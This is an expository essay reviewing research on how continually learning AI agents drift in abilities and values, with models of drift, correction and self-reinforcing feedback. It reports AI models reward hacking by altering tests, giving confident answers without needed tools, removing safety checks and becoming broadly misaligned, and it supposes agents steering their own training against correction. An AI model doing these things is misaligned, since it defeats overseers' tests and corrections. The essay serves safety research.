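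Forgetting depended closely on the KL divergence between the original and the trained model, measured on prompts from the new task. A simple curve in KL accounted for 71% of the variation in forgetting in the language models, and 96% in a toy task where a small network labelled images of digits as even or odd. In the toy task, the size of the weight change accounted for at most 58% of the variation, and the change in internal activations for at most 55%. An operator could find KL convenient because it can be measured on the agent's current work, without a list of everything the agent could do before.

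Shenfeld and colleagues also used the toy task to test whether reinforcement learning itself reduces forgetting. Any even digit counted as a correct label for an even image, so many different labellings were perfect. They calculated which perfect labelling was closest to the original model's outputs, then used it for supervised training. The resulting network forgot even less than the one trained with reinforcement learning. Forgetting therefore seems to depend on how far the training answers are from the model's own, rather than on the training algorithm.

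A comparison on the chemistry questions supports the same conclusion. In reinforcement learning, unlike supervised training, the model learns from its own answers and also learns to avoid wrong ones. Training the model only to imitate its own correct answers preserved old abilities about as well as GRPO did, while a method that used wrong answers from another model caused about as much forgetting as supervised training.

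Some short algebra shows why a model's own successes keep it close to where it started. Let $p(y)$ be the model's probability for each answer, and let $s$ be the probability that its answer is correct. Discarding the wrong answers leaves a distribution $q(y) = p(y)/s$ over the correct ones, with

$$D_{KL}(q\,\|\,p) = \log\frac{1}{s}$$

For any other distribution $r$ over correct answers,

$$D_{KL}(r\,\|\,p) = \log\frac{1}{s} + D_{KL}(r\,\|\,q)$$

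The second term is never negative, so $q$ is the closest distribution that always gives a correct answer. If the model is already right a quarter of the time, learning from its own successes requires a divergence of about 1.4. Copying one supplied answer to which it gave a probability of one in a million requires about 13.8. Under idealized conditions, Shenfeld and colleagues prove that reinforcement learning with a right-or-wrong reward ends at the closest solution available to the model. (The proof weights answers by the new model's probabilities, while their best predictor of forgetting weights them by the old model's. In the toy task, both versions predicted forgetting well.)

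### Peaks in the output distribution

*Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern in four Llama and Qwen models with up to 8 billion weights. The supervised examples came from a 70-billion-weight Llama model. The table gives results for Llama 3.1 8B, in percentage points. "Loss elsewhere" is the average fall in accuracy on the tasks the model didn't train on.

| New task | Supervised: gain | Supervised: loss elsewhere | GRPO: gain | GRPO: loss elsewhere |
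|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| General knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Arithmetic puzzles | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |

They explain it through *modes*, the peaks in a model's distribution of possible outputs. Supervised training heavily penalizes a model for giving low probability to any target answer, so the model spreads its probability to cover them all. Reinforcement learning penalizes it for producing answers that are rare in the target distribution, so probability tends to concentrate on one peak. One might expect this to make reinforcement learning more forgetful, since a model could abandon its old peak for a new one.

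Chen and colleagues simulated reinforcement learning and supervised training with bell curves. When the model had only one peak, reinforcement learning forgot slightly more than supervised training, because that peak had to move to the new task. When the model began with two peaks, one for its old knowledge and one closer to the new task, reinforcement learning moved the second peak into place and left the first largely intact, while supervised training took probability away from the first. A language model already trained on an enormous range of text is surely more like the version with two peaks.

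The protection weakened when the new task was far from both peaks. An agent that switched from Python to another programming language would probably keep its old habits, but one that had to learn something quite unlike its earlier work might not.

Chen's team is less convinced that KL explains the forgetting. Across their models, methods and tasks, KL and forgetting had a correlation of only 0.52. After reinforcement learning on arithmetic puzzles, their smallest Llama model had a KL divergence of 70.6 from the original and had lost nothing on other tasks. After supervised training on general-knowledge answers that the original model had generated, the divergence was 39.3 and scores on other tasks fell by 34.6 points. Within each task, reinforcement learning still had the lowest KL and the least forgetting. KL may therefore be useful for comparing methods on one kind of task, but a fixed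 KL limit would be hard to justify for an agent that does varied work.

### Old outputs and fresh outputs

That last result, a loss of 34.6 points, came from a model trained for two epochs on its own correct answers, all collected before training began. As the weights changed, those answers became less and less like what the current model would have written.

Chen and colleagues found that generating new answers at the start of each epoch was enough to reduce forgetting to little or none in the two Qwen models they tried it on. Accuracy on the new task was at least as high as with supplied answers. Each epoch covered 12,000 or 13,000 prompts, so the data didn't need to be perfectly fresh.

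An agent that learned every night from that day's 1,000 experiences would be well within this range. It would fall outside the range if its operator made several passes through a year of saved logs, or trained it on code that users had rewritten or on the work of a stronger model from another company. Many plausible designs combine these sources, and the on-policy share of the training data could matter as much for an agent's drift as the learning rate does.

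### From abilities to values

Both studies mainly measure whether a model keeps its abilities. Chen and colleagues include two tests of how models handle harmful requests, but their main results average these with tests of skill. We can only infer that values would survive equally well. The inference is reasonable for dispositions that have no bearing on the reward, since the same weights hold abilities and dispositions. For example, there is little reason to expect an agent to become less honest by learning chemistry from its own correct answers.

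But these experiments rewarded correct answers, which a model can give without changing its values. If a reward can be earned only through bad conduct, even the model closest to the original that earns it will behave badly. Staying near the original model would then, at best, limit the side effects.

Wang and colleagues tested such a reward on o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model. They gave it 6,000 prompts about code, health, law or car maintenance, and a second model rewarded it for insecure code or inaccurate advice. Misalignment on unrelated questions rose as training continued, but later versions became incoherent. The team therefore reported results from the last version of each run in which at most 5% of answers were garbled or off-topic, and found significant misalignment in many of these runs. In control runs that rewarded accurate answers, the models never became misaligned.

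So a model can become broadly misaligned without being given a set of bad answers. However, Wang and colleagues plot training curves for one run of each kind, and misalignment took substantially more steps to appear with reinforcement learning than with supervised training. That agrees with the toy model, although a step in one method isn't equivalent to a step in the other. In one run, o3-mini never learned to give bad health advice reliably and never became misaligned. Perhaps it produced too little bad advice for the grader to reinforce, though training runs can also fail for other reasons.

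The models' written reasoning gives some idea of what the reward was amplifying. Before training, o3-mini's reasoning often mentioned that it was answering as ChatGPT. After the models were rewarded for bad answers, their reasoning referred more often to other characters, including a "bad boy persona" and DAN, a character from a well-known jailbreak. Their earlier training data probably included such characters, so the reward could strengthen them without any example to copy.

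### Rewards that a model can cheat

*Reward hacking* is a more realistic danger than an operator deliberately rewarding bad advice. A model does this when it earns its reward by exploiting a flaw in the grading, for example by altering the tests that its code is supposed to pass. Wang and colleagues examined a version of o3-mini trained under a weak grader, which was cheating in about 80% of attempts by the end of training. A version trained on the same kind of problems under a stricter grader almost never cheated.

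The main test detected no misalignment in the cheating o3-mini, as with the team's cheating version of GPT-4o. But the longer o3-mini trained to cheat, the more often it confidently answered questions that required tools it didn't have and removed safety checks that got in the way of its goal. The cheating had generalized at least to dishonesty in similar situations, without producing the open malice that the main test measures.

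Dubiński and colleagues describe an Anthropic study, *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking* (MacDiarmid et al., 2025), that found a broader effect. Models that learned to cheat in a realistic reinforcement-learning pipeline, where they reasoned in writing before answering, became misaligned in other ways too. Later safety training removed the misalignment in chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained in some tests where the model worked as an agent. The main test Wang's team used consists of chat questions, which may partly explain why it detected nothing.

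MacDiarmid's team also tried *inoculation prompting*, which means telling the model during training that the unwanted behaviour is acceptable. This reduced the misalignment by 75% to 90%. Cheating thus seems to cause misalignment mainly when the model associates it with being a bad character, and such associations come from earlier training.

Reward hacking is probably the most important of these cases for a continually learning agent, because nobody has to supply anything bad. The agent only needs to find a shortcut occasionally and have a grader that misses it. Cursor's coding model similarly learned to avoid penalties by issuing invalid commands, although the company's account covers only the cheating, not any wider change in the model's conduct.

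### The same bad behaviour, on-policy and off-policy

Dubiński and colleagues compared training a model on its own answers with training it on another model's. They used only supervised training, to test the effect of learning from one's own answers without the rest of reinforcement learning. They told GPT-4.1 and Qwen3-32B, an open model, to answer trivia questions with obvious falsehoods and everything else truthfully. Then they trained each model on its own false answers or on the other model's, with the same instruction in place.

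A model trained on its own typical answers learns almost nothing, because it already gives those answers the right probabilities. So that training would change the model, the team discarded every answer that contained a word beginning with "a".

When the training instruction was present again at test time, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers to the usual general questions 11.6% of the time after training on its own falsehoods, compared with 21.6% after training on Qwen's. The GPT-4.1 trained on its own falsehoods showed no misalignment when the instruction only resembled the original or asked for right answers instead. Training on its own outputs also helped DeepSeek-V3.1 considerably, but it didn't help Qwen3-32B in the same way.

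In a further test, Dubiński and colleagues trained DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-32B on data at five distances from the model's own style. The less probable the training answers were under the model, the more misaligned it became when the cue was present. This extends the pattern in *RL's Razor* from abilities to something closer to values, and it is the best direct evidence here that value drift depends on how far the training answers are from the model's own. However, the evidence comes from small supervised runs on deliberate lies, and the on-policy rate of 11.6% is considerable.

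### The importance of the starting disposition

Safety training made little difference to how misaligned GPT-4o became after supervised training on bad advice. With reinforcement learning, though, a version of o3-mini without safety training became substantially more misaligned than the ordinary version. Wang and colleagues suggest that a model's initial behaviour matters more when it learns from its own outputs, which the toy model also predicts.

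Both versions of o3-mini scored 0% on the misalignment test before the training, so the test didn't detect whatever difference in disposition later made them diverge. To forecast an agent's drift from its initial disposition, an operator would need a much more sensitive measure, perhaps a count of how often the agent tries a forbidden shortcut in thousands of attempts at real work.

*Value Drifts*, a study by Bhatia and colleagues that tracked models' stances on contested topics, offers some indirect support. Supervised training largely set the models' expressed values, and later preference training, which teaches a model to favour one of two answers over the other, changed them little. This would be consistent with early training fixing a disposition that later, gentler training mostly preserves. But preference training isn't always on-policy, and a pair of answers that express similar values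 doesn't train a model to change its own.

On-policy learning probably slows an agent's drift at first and makes its later drift depend more on the dispositions it started with. A well-behaved agent with a good grader might hardly drift at all. But if the grader rewards some rare bad habit, slow drift in the first few months would be poor evidence that the agent is safe. In the toy model, an agent that starts with 1% bad answers is still at only about 2% halfway through the training it takes to reach 50%.

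## Replay and corrective training

An operator can counteract an agent's drift by mixing earlier data into every update, or by retraining the agent on good behaviour after it has drifted, instead of relying on ordinary work to do so. Several experiments suggest that misalignment is surprisingly easy to undo. But to check the result, most of these experiments used general questions that miss conditional misalignment, so the correction may be less complete than it looks.

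### Why new training overwrites old behaviour

A training step lowers the loss on the current batch, and that loss doesn't measure whether the model keeps what it learned earlier. The step will therefore change weights that an old skill or habit depends on if doing so lowers the loss. Many such steps in a row produce catastrophic forgetting.

Replay puts the old behaviour back into the loss. If a share $q$ of each batch comes from old data, the model minimizes

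$$L(\theta) = (1-q)\,L_{\text{new}}(\theta) + q\,L_{\text{old}}(\theta)$$

A change that damages the old behaviour now raises the second term. This limits drift but doesn't prevent it. Suppose new work pushes a disposition with constant force $g$, and the loss on old data rises by $kx^2/2$ when the disposition has moved by $x$. The two forces balance at

$$x^{*} = \frac{1-q}{q}\cdot\frac{g}{k}$$

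With 1% replay the disposition moves by $99\,g/k$, with 10% by $9\,g/k$ and with 20% by $4\,g/k$, so most of the reduction comes from the first few per cent. But $k$ depends on what the old examples contain. If they are all coding exercises, $k$ may be close to zero for honesty towards customers, and no amount of replay would protect that honesty.

Researchers have also had models generate their own replay data. This seems risky for a drifting agent, because its examples would reflect any drift so far. A saved copy of the original model would be a safer source.

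### Recent experience and trusted data

Replay can also mean training on an agent's recent attempts more than once, so that it learns more from each. CLaaS, the continual-learning service proposed by Fallah and colleagues, does this. It stores each recent attempt in a buffer, together with a score from an automatic checker. A separate process draws random batches from the buffer, uses them to update a LoRA adapter, and loads the adapter into the running agent. The system discards the oldest attempts when the buffer is full, and discards any attempt after a set number of updates.

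Fallah and colleagues tested CLaaS on 100 scenarios in which an agent had to follow several complicated rules while another model tried to talk it into breaking them. The attacker adapted as the agent improved. The agent succeeded 27% of the time before training and 75% after training with the best of three learning algorithms. Its success on earlier scenarios fell by only about 4 points from its peak. With one of the other algorithms, keeping attempts for longer helped up to 25 updates, but keeping them for 50 made training unstable because the stored attempts no longer resembled what the current model would write.

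This test measures forgetting of skills that the agent learned during the test. The buffer has no examples of how the model behaved before release, so replay can't pull the agent back towards that behaviour. Replay also repeats bad examples as often as good ones. If each update draws $M$ attempts from a buffer of $B$, and an attempt stays for $A$ updates, the agent trains on it $MA/B$ times on average. With batches of 16, a buffer of 200 and a limit of 25 updates (all invented numbers), a shortcut that the checker wrongly accepts is rewarded twice on average instead of once.

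A long buffer does have one advantage in that it spreads bad experience over more updates. Suppose the buffer holds the last 28 days of work and one week of that work is bad. The bad share of each update climbs to 25%, stays there for three weeks and then falls to zero. Without the buffer, it would be 100% for a week. If each example is used once on average either way, the total amount of bad experience used in training is the same, but its peak share of an update is much lower with the buffer.

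In replay of *trusted data*, the operator keeps a fixed collection of examples that people have checked, such as honest answers and appropriate refusals, and includes some in every update. Because the collection is fixed, bad data from the agent's work can't contaminate it.

*To Retain or to Adapt?* (2026) compares learners on sequences of tasks and finds that training on the tasks jointly gives a large, growing advantage when they change slowly, as with photographs of the same ten kinds of object from 2004 to 2014. When the tasks change sharply, joint training gives no advantage and sometimes does harm. A sharp change in an agent's work may therefore be a reason to drop old data about skills, but it is a poor reason to drop trusted examples of conduct, because the honesty an operator wants stays much the same whether the agent writes code or handles invoices.

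### How easily misalignment is undone

Wang and colleagues trained GPT-4o on secure code after 6,000 examples of insecure code had made it misaligned. After 35 steps of four examples each (140 in total, though the paper reports 120), only 0.1% of its answers to the general questions were misaligned, and that was a single ambiguous case. Training the misaligned model on correct health advice, unrelated to code, left 0.5% of its answers misaligned after the same number of steps.

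About 140 good examples largely reversed the visible effect of 6,000 bad ones. This ratio probably overstates how much stronger good data is, since the misalignment may have appeared well before the last bad example. If Wang and colleagues are right that bad data strengthens a character the model had already learned, a small amount of good data may be enough to restore the usual assistant character, which the model has learned at least as well.

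The correction was also less complete than it appears from those figures. On a wider set of tests, every kind of misbehaviour declined, but some were still above their original level after 180 steps. The model corrected with health advice wrote insecure code more often than the one corrected with secure code. Good examples from another field seem to suppress the broad misalignment but leave more of the narrow bad habit in place. For an agent, that habit may matter most because it affects daily work.

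Dubiński and colleagues looked for misalignment that general questions would miss. They trained GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 100, 1,000 or 10,000 harmless chats. After 10,000 chats, the model gave almost no misaligned answers to plain questions. With a code-like system prompt, 0.41% of its answers were misaligned, about ten times the rate without the prompt, and these came from only two of the eight questions. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers. The 0.41% figure is uncertain because it represents only about ten answers, given 100 answers per question in each of three training runs, but the team found the same pattern in DeepSeek-V3.1.

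Still, 0.41% is far below the 22% to 25% that the same prompt produced when the team mixed chats and insecure code into a single dataset. Correcting a model afterwards therefore seems to work much better than diluting the bad data, probably because the latest training has the most influence and the model forgets some of the bad training before it. In continual learning, though, the next batch of work comes after the correction, so the model can forget the correction in the same way.

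#### Repeated cycles

If a few dozen examples can realign a model, a similar number might misalign it again. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on risky financial advice, then safe advice, then risky advice again. They also ran the phases in the opposite order, starting with safe advice. The results looked reassuring at first, because the model realigned within 40 examples of safe advice and then stayed aligned when they tried to misalign it again.

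Rao and colleagues then noticed that the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When they rewrote the safe answers to similar lengths, risky advice misaligned the realigned model again, and they could repeat the cycle. Bad medical advice gave similar results. The apparent immunity therefore came at least partly from answer length, a surface feature of the data. Perhaps the model had learned to associate long answers with good advice, but they didn't test this.

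It is less clear how the speed of realignment changed. According to the abstract, rapid realignment largely disappeared once the lengths matched, but the results section describes realignment soon after the change and emphasizes the renewed misalignment. The experiments also cover only one model. Even so, they give an operator little reason to expect an agent to become harder to misalign each time someone corrects it. They also suggest that corrective examples should match the agent's ordinary work in length and format, because otherwise the correction may look stronger than it is.

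#### Later training on unrelated work

Drift might also fade without any deliberate correction. In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* described an experiment with a model about the size of o4-mini, one of the company's reasoning models. After pre-training, OpenAI trained one copy on 230,000 documents about AIs that choose to misbehave, another on as many documents about AIs that behave well, and a third on neither. All three then went through a long course of supervised and reinforcement learning on math, code and reasoning questions, with no safety training.

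The copies still differed in the expected order on multiple-choice questions similar to the documents. On most chat tests, the two copies trained on documents about AI behaviour scored about the same, and on agentic tests the average scores of all three did not differ significantly. The effects of the bad documents therefore tended to disappear in settings unlike the documents.

That is encouraging, but the effects of the good documents disappeared just as much. Extensive training on ordinary tasks may erase the effects of whatever training came before it, including the training a developer relies on for good behaviour. The experiment is also only loosely comparable to a working agent, because the documents were stories about AIs rather than examples of the model's own misconduct, and the later training was probably far more extensive than a month of nightly updates.

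### Forgotten or only out of reach

When corrective training stops a bad behaviour, the weights may still contain most of what produced it. *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?* (O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues, 2026), a study of facts, shows how this can happen. The researchers taught copies of a small Qwen model 20 invented facts in sequence, such as one about a metal that melts when cooled. Some copies saw the same sentence repeated for each fact, and others saw 24 varied examples. After the last fact, the copies trained on repeated sentences answered 1% of questions about earlier facts correctly, compared with 46% for those trained on varied examples.

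The team then varied the training for an early fact and for ten later ones separately. Using varied examples for the later facts raised retention of the early fact by about 38 points. Using them for the early fact made no clear difference. If dispositions behaved like facts, an agent's good conduct would depend more on the variety of its later work than on how its developer had trained that conduct in the first place. (Developers train for good conduct far more heavily than anyone trained these facts, so the comparison may be too pessimistic.)

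O'Neill and colleagues also looked at 54 cases in which a model trained on repeated sentences failed every question about an earlier fact. The model still gave the original statement of the fact a higher probability than it had before learning the fact, and a median of 69% of the original gain remained. Most of its wrong answers gave the newest fact instead. An earlier version of the study, *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026), followed facts through 20 to 100 later updates and similarly concluded that later training had changed which facts the model gave in answer to questions without erasing the earlier ones.

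Corrective training could affect misalignment in the same way, by teaching the model good answers to common questions while other prompts can still produce the misaligned behaviour. This would be consistent with the misalignment that survived 10,000 chats. However, the facts study didn't show that anyone could recover the forgotten facts, and a raised probability for one sentence is indirect evidence.

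These results also suggest that corrective data should be varied. Repeating a few approved answers every night would be like the repeated-sentence training, which moved the weights further than varied examples did and disrupted more of what the model had learned. The agent would also soon memorize those answers. The loss on them would then be close to zero, so training on them would correct almost nothing while the agent's behaviour elsewhere continued to change.

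### The balance between drift and correction

Suppose an agent drifts by $d$ points a day, and corrective training each night removes a share $c$ of the total. If $x_n$ is the drift left after the correction on day $n$, then

$$x_{n+1} = (1-c)(x_n + d)$$

The level stops changing when $x_{n+1} = x_n$, which gives

$$x^{*} = \frac{d\,(1-c)}{c}$$

With $d = 0.5$ and $c = 10\%$, drift measured just after each correction levels off at 4.5 points, getting 90% of the way there in about three weeks. Without correction, it would reach 50 points after 100 days. Even a weak correction has a large effect if the operator repeats it, because it removes more drift when more has built up.

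The frequency of sessions also matters. Seven nightly sessions that each remove 10% of the drift together remove about 52% of any given amount. A single weekly session of that combined strength would let drift swing between 3.2 points just after a session and 6.7 just before the next, whereas nightly sessions keep it between 4.5 and 5.

The equation assumes that each correction session removes a fixed *share* of the drift. If each session instead removed at most a fixed amount, say 0.4 points, then drift of 0.5 points a day would still accumulate at 0.1 points a day. The experiments mostly measure a single round of correction, so they don't show which assumption is more accurate. The value of $c$ probably also differs between behaviours. Wang and colleagues removed nearly all the misalignment on general questions in 35 steps, which suggests a very high $c$ for that behaviour, but other kinds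 of misbehaviour took longer. With a $c$ of only 2%, drift of 0.5 points a day would level off at 24.5 points.

#### Drift that escapes correction

Now suppose a tenth of the drift appears only in contexts that the operator doesn't test and the corrective examples don't cover. Correction removes none of that tenth, so it grows by 0.05 points a day. The other nine tenths settle at 4.05 points.

| Day | Corrected part | Escaping part | Total |
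|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.64 | 0.50 | 3.14 |
| 30 | 3.88 | 1.50 | 5.38 |
| 100 | 4.05 | 5.00 | 9.05 |
| 365 | 4.05 | 18.25 | 22.30 |

The operator's tests would show drift levelling off at about 4 points in the second month. The escaping part would pass the corrected part on day 81 and keep growing. Doubling $c$ to 20% would lower the corrected part to 1.8 points and improve the test results, but the escaping part would still reach 5 points by day 100.

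One tenth is a guess, and the evidence is consistent with a much smaller or larger share. In GPT-4o, the rate remaining after 10,000 chats was 0.41%, less than a fiftieth of the rate under the same prompt in the models trained on mixed data. But in Anthropic's study of reward hacking, up to 70% of the misalignment survived safety training in some tests on agent tasks. The drift that escapes correction may also not grow linearly, since ordinary work could remove some of it by chance.

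Reducing $d$ lowers both parts. When monitoring showed that Cursor's coding model was avoiding edits, Jackson and colleagues changed the reward rule that had caused it. Halving the drift at its source in this way halves the escaping part too, which extra corrective training can't do. (An agent could also change $d$ through its own conduct, and so work against the correction.)

### Character training during deployment

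*Character training* teaches a model to associate its role as an assistant with a chosen set of traits. *Open Character Training* (2025) provides an open implementation and applies it to three open models with 11 characters. Part of the synthetic training data comes from Constitutional AI, in which a model judges and revises answers according to written principles, and part comes from dialogues in which the model reflects on its own character. The resulting characters resisted attempts to change them in conversation better than characters created by a prompt or by steering the model's activations. This is only weak evidence about continual learning, because resisting such attempts is easier than persisting through months of weight updates.

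*How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* argues that safety training now has a "last-mover advantage", because developers can do it after the other training and then freeze the weights. When an agent learns from its work, that learning comes after the safety training. The essay proposes a little character training each day, which would restore the developer's advantage each night, though the next day's learning would reduce it again.

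Character training would fit naturally into Cursor's cycle just before the tests that each new version must pass. It would have to come before the tests because it is another update, and the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative points out that an evaluation stays valid only until the next update.

The examples would need to come from the kinds of work the agent has recently done, since general conversations about honesty might correct little beyond how it behaves in conversation. The operator would also have to decide who writes them. If the agent writes its own reflections, as in open character training, they may reproduce any drift in its values. Having the original model write the examples avoids this, but that model has not been trained on the agent's newer tasks.

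One objection is that most defences were designed for a single training run and may protect an agent only briefly when bad data keeps arriving. For example, BLOCK-EM's penalty on changes in internal features worked fairly well only for the first epoch. In *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems*, Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026) argue more generally that static defences are inadequate for agents that keep modifying themselves, although they are mainly concerned with attackers.

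The arithmetic supports the objection for any defence that only slows drift. If a defence blocks 90% of the drift in the example above, the agent reaches 5 points instead of 50 after 100 days, which would count as a success in a short experiment, but it still reaches 50 points after 1,000 days. Regular correction avoids this problem because it removes more drift as drift builds up, but it protects the agent only in the contexts it covers.

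An operator could limit the part that escapes by returning to the original weights from time to time. In the example, a yearly restart would keep it to about 18 points at most, and a quarterly one would keep it below 5. But the agent would also lose its new skills and have to relearn them from stored work that still contained the unnoticed bad examples. Relearning from the whole store in shuffled order would at least dilute those examples, and the operator could first remove any it had since learned to recognize.

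## When an agent influences what it learns from

A working agent's dispositions partly determine the experiences it learns from next, an influence called *self-selection*. A small change in those dispositions could therefore alter the next day's training data and cause further change. The calculations so far did not include self-selection; the daily push towards drift came from outside the agent and stayed the same however far the agent had drifted.

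### Routes of self-selection

Lin and colleagues describe a self-modifying agent as one whose updates each depend on the record of what it observed and did and on the feedback it received. The agent's dispositions can affect both the record and the feedback.

The most direct influence is that the agent's actions produce its training data, as in all on-policy learning. Those actions also change the conditions it works in later. A coding agent that leaves hasty fixes in a project will have to build on them next week, and its training data will then contain more hasty fixes.

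An agent may also have some choice over its tasks. When Cursor's coding model learned to ask questions instead of making risky edits, it presumably collected fewer examples of risky edits. Similarly, an agent that picks customers' requests from a queue and avoids the awkward ones gets little practice at giving people bad news.

Some systems let the model grade or filter its own data. Lin and colleagues describe self-rewarding language models, which write answers, score them and train on the resulting preferences. If such a model became slightly more tolerant of exaggeration, it would score exaggerated answers higher and train itself to exaggerate more. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) treats selection by the model as a regular stage of self-improvement. Operators have good reasons to adopt it. One web crawler in the survey uses a scoring model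 to choose which pages to fetch. It fetched only 21% of the pages, but a model trained on them reached over 95% of the performance achieved with an ideal selection.

Some agents also influence what they learn from through memory, because they store only the lessons they draw from their attempts rather than every interaction. An agent that blames its failures on unclear instructions will store different lessons from one that blames its own carelessness. If the operator later trains the agent on those lessons, the selection affects its weights too.

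Finally, an agent could deliberately steer its training by choosing actions for their effect on the next update. The other routes don't require intent, because any habit that affects the data is enough.

### Loop gain

The simplest model of self-selection adds one term to the balance between drift and correction. Let $x_n$ be the level of drift at step $n$, in percentage points of misaligned answers. Then

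$$x_{n+1} = x_n + d + a x_n - c x_n$$

where $d$ is the push from outside, $c$ is the share of existing drift that correction removes, and $a$ is self-reinforcement, the extra drift that each point of existing drift causes. The level stops changing at

$$x^{*} = \frac{d}{c-a} = \frac{d}{c}\cdot\frac{1}{1-g}, \qquad g = \frac{a}{c}$$

The ratio $g$ is the *loop gain*. When $g$ is below 1, correction outweighs self-reinforcement, and the level settles at $1/(1-g)$ times what it would be without self-reinforcement. When $g$ is above 1, drift reinforces itself faster than correction removes it, so the level never settles. The table uses invented values, with $d = 0.1$ points and $c = 0.10$.

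| Self-reinforcement $a$ | Loop gain | After 10 steps | After 100 steps | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.65 | 1.00 | 1 |
| 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.80 | 1.99 | 2 |
| 0.09 | 0.9 | 0.96 | 6.34 | 10 |
| 0.12 | 1.2 | 1.09 | 31.2 | no limit |

After ten steps, the agents with gains of 0.9 and 1.2 are only 0.13 points apart, and an operator would need a very large number of test questions to tell them apart, even though the first will eventually level off at 10 points and the second will never level off.

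Even in the runaway case, the level rises smoothly. With $a = 0.12$, it eventually doubles about every 35 steps. A misalignment rate can't exceed 100%, so growth must later slow, making the curve S-shaped. Someone who tested the agent only twice a year might still call the change sudden.

How much an operator gains by reducing $d$, for example by fixing a bad reward rule, also depends on the loop gain. Halving $d$ halves the final level if the loop gain is below 1, but only delays the growth by about one doubling time (35 steps here) if it is above 1.

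Fine-tuning experiments can help estimate $a$ as well as $d$. Suppose again that 6,000 bad examples raise misalignment by 20 points and that the agent learns from 1,000 experiences a day. If each extra point of misalignment makes ten more of those experiences bad, and training reinforces all ten, then $a$ is $10 \times 20/6{,}000$, or about 0.033 per day. The loop gain is about a third with correction of 10% a day and about 1.7 with correction of 2%. This estimate of $a$ is probably too high, because bad answers that a model writes itself seem to change it less than supplied ones do. A grader that rejected nine in ten of the bad attempts would also cut $a$ to a tenth.

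If the correction is also done by training, lowering the learning rate doesn't change the loop gain, because it reduces $a$ and $c$ by the same proportion.

### Fresh data from people

Taori and Hashimoto (2022), in *Data Feedback Loops*, derive a similar result for models that train on data scraped from the internet. In their main example, some people tag their photos by hand and others let a model do it. The developer then scrapes all the photos and trains the next version on them. In each round, people add $m$ new labels and the model adds $k$. Taori and Hashimoto assume that a newly trained model is at most $\delta$ more biased than its training data, and they show that its bias never exceeds that of the human labels by more than

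$$\frac{m+k}{m}\,\delta$$

In the worst case, the model's labels have an extra bias of $B+\delta$, where $B$ is the extra bias in the dataset. In the long run, the model makes a share $g = k/(m+k)$ of the labels, and the human labels have no extra bias, so $B = g(B+\delta)$. The model's extra bias is then $B+\delta = \delta/(1-g)$, which is the same as Taori and Hashimoto's bound. The model's share of new data therefore acts as the loop gain. The bound is $2\delta$ when the model makes half the labels and $100\delta$ when it makes 99% of them. The bias stays bounded as long as people keep contributing labels.

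That guarantee depends on assumptions that a working agent could easily violate. People must keep supplying labels from an unchanging source, and the model must not affect which inputs occur. The second assumption is reasonable for photo tags, because a tagging model has little effect on which photos people take, but an agent violates it by choosing its tasks. $\delta$ also has to hold whatever labels the dataset contains. The bound would no longer apply if a more biased dataset made training add more bias, as in a model that grades its own answers ever more leniently.

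The size of $\delta$ depends partly on how the model turns its probabilities into answers. Taori and Hashimoto imagine photos of healthcare workers that could show either a nurse or a doctor, in a dataset with twice as many nurses. A model that always gives the likelier label calls every worker a nurse. If it labels half of the new photos, five-sixths of the new labels will be "nurse" instead of two-thirds. A model that labels a random two-thirds as nurses leaves the balance unchanged. In their experiments on text generation, random sampling was also much more stable than searching for the most probable text. Reinforcement learning tends to concentrate a model's probability on a few high-scoring answers, so an agent trained that way may behave more like the model that always gives the likelier label.

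### What a chain of learners converges to

Loop gain describes how far a bias can grow but not which biases grow. Researchers who study the evolution of language have looked at that question through *iterated learning*, in which each learner learns from data the previous learner produced.

Griffiths and Kalish (2007), in *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, analyse chains of Bayesian learners. A Bayesian learner starts with a *prior*, a probability for each hypothesis before seeing any data, and then shifts probability towards the hypotheses that fit the data. Griffiths and Kalish treat the prior as a measure of how much evidence a learner would need to adopt a hypothesis, so a strong prior for a language means only that the language is easy to learn.

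They illustrate the theory with two languages that share one word but apply it to partly different objects. Suppose the languages agree on half of all objects, speakers make a mistake 5% of the time, and each learner hears one example. Every learner's prior gives the first language a probability of 60%. If each learner then picks a language at random according to its updated probabilities, the effect of the starting language fades. After a speaker of the second language, the next learner has a 36% chance of adopting the first language, the one after that has a 50% chance, and the fifth has a 59% chance. The probability converges to the prior of 60% because every learner applies the prior, while the starting language directly affects only the first learner.

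The outcome is different if each learner adopts whichever language seems more probable. In the long run, learners then speak the first language about 95% of the time, and this figure is the same for any prior between 50% and 95%. A preference too slight to notice in a single learner can therefore determine which language most of the chain speaks. Griffiths and Kalish point out that the usual way of training neural networks resembles this kind of learning. *Computational Explanations of Semantic Universals* (2026) describes a simulation by Carcassi and two colleagues in which chains of small neural networks showed a similar effect. The networks learned expressions like "at least three", which stay true as the number grows, slightly more easily than irregular ones. Over 300 generations, this small difference was enough to produce such expressions from random starting points.

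In *Bias Amplification in Language Model Evolution*, Ren, Guo and colleagues apply the theory to language models and add a filter, such as a grader that rejects failed answers. They prove that a long enough chain settles on a hypothesis that the prior favours among those that pass the filter.

A filter therefore can't remove a bias that has no effect on passing. In one test by Ren and colleagues, models worked out which objects switch on a light and wrote new examples for the next copy of the model, which read them in its prompt. The wording of the instructions made the models favour one rule about a single object, though the original eight examples also fit other rules. When an outside checker tested each proposed rule against those examples, accuracy rose in all four models, in one case from 4.8 to 7.7 correct out of eight. The share of chains ending with the favoured rule rose in three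 models and didn't fall in the fourth. Ren and colleagues also saw amplification when they updated a model's weights. Its answers grew longer from round to round, though they were shorter and grew more slowly in a run where the team told the grader to prefer concise ones.

This suggests that checking whether an agent succeeded at a job won't prevent it from becoming more flattering or secretive if those traits don't affect how well it does the job. Its dispositions would move towards whatever is easiest for the model to learn, which may not be what its developer trained.

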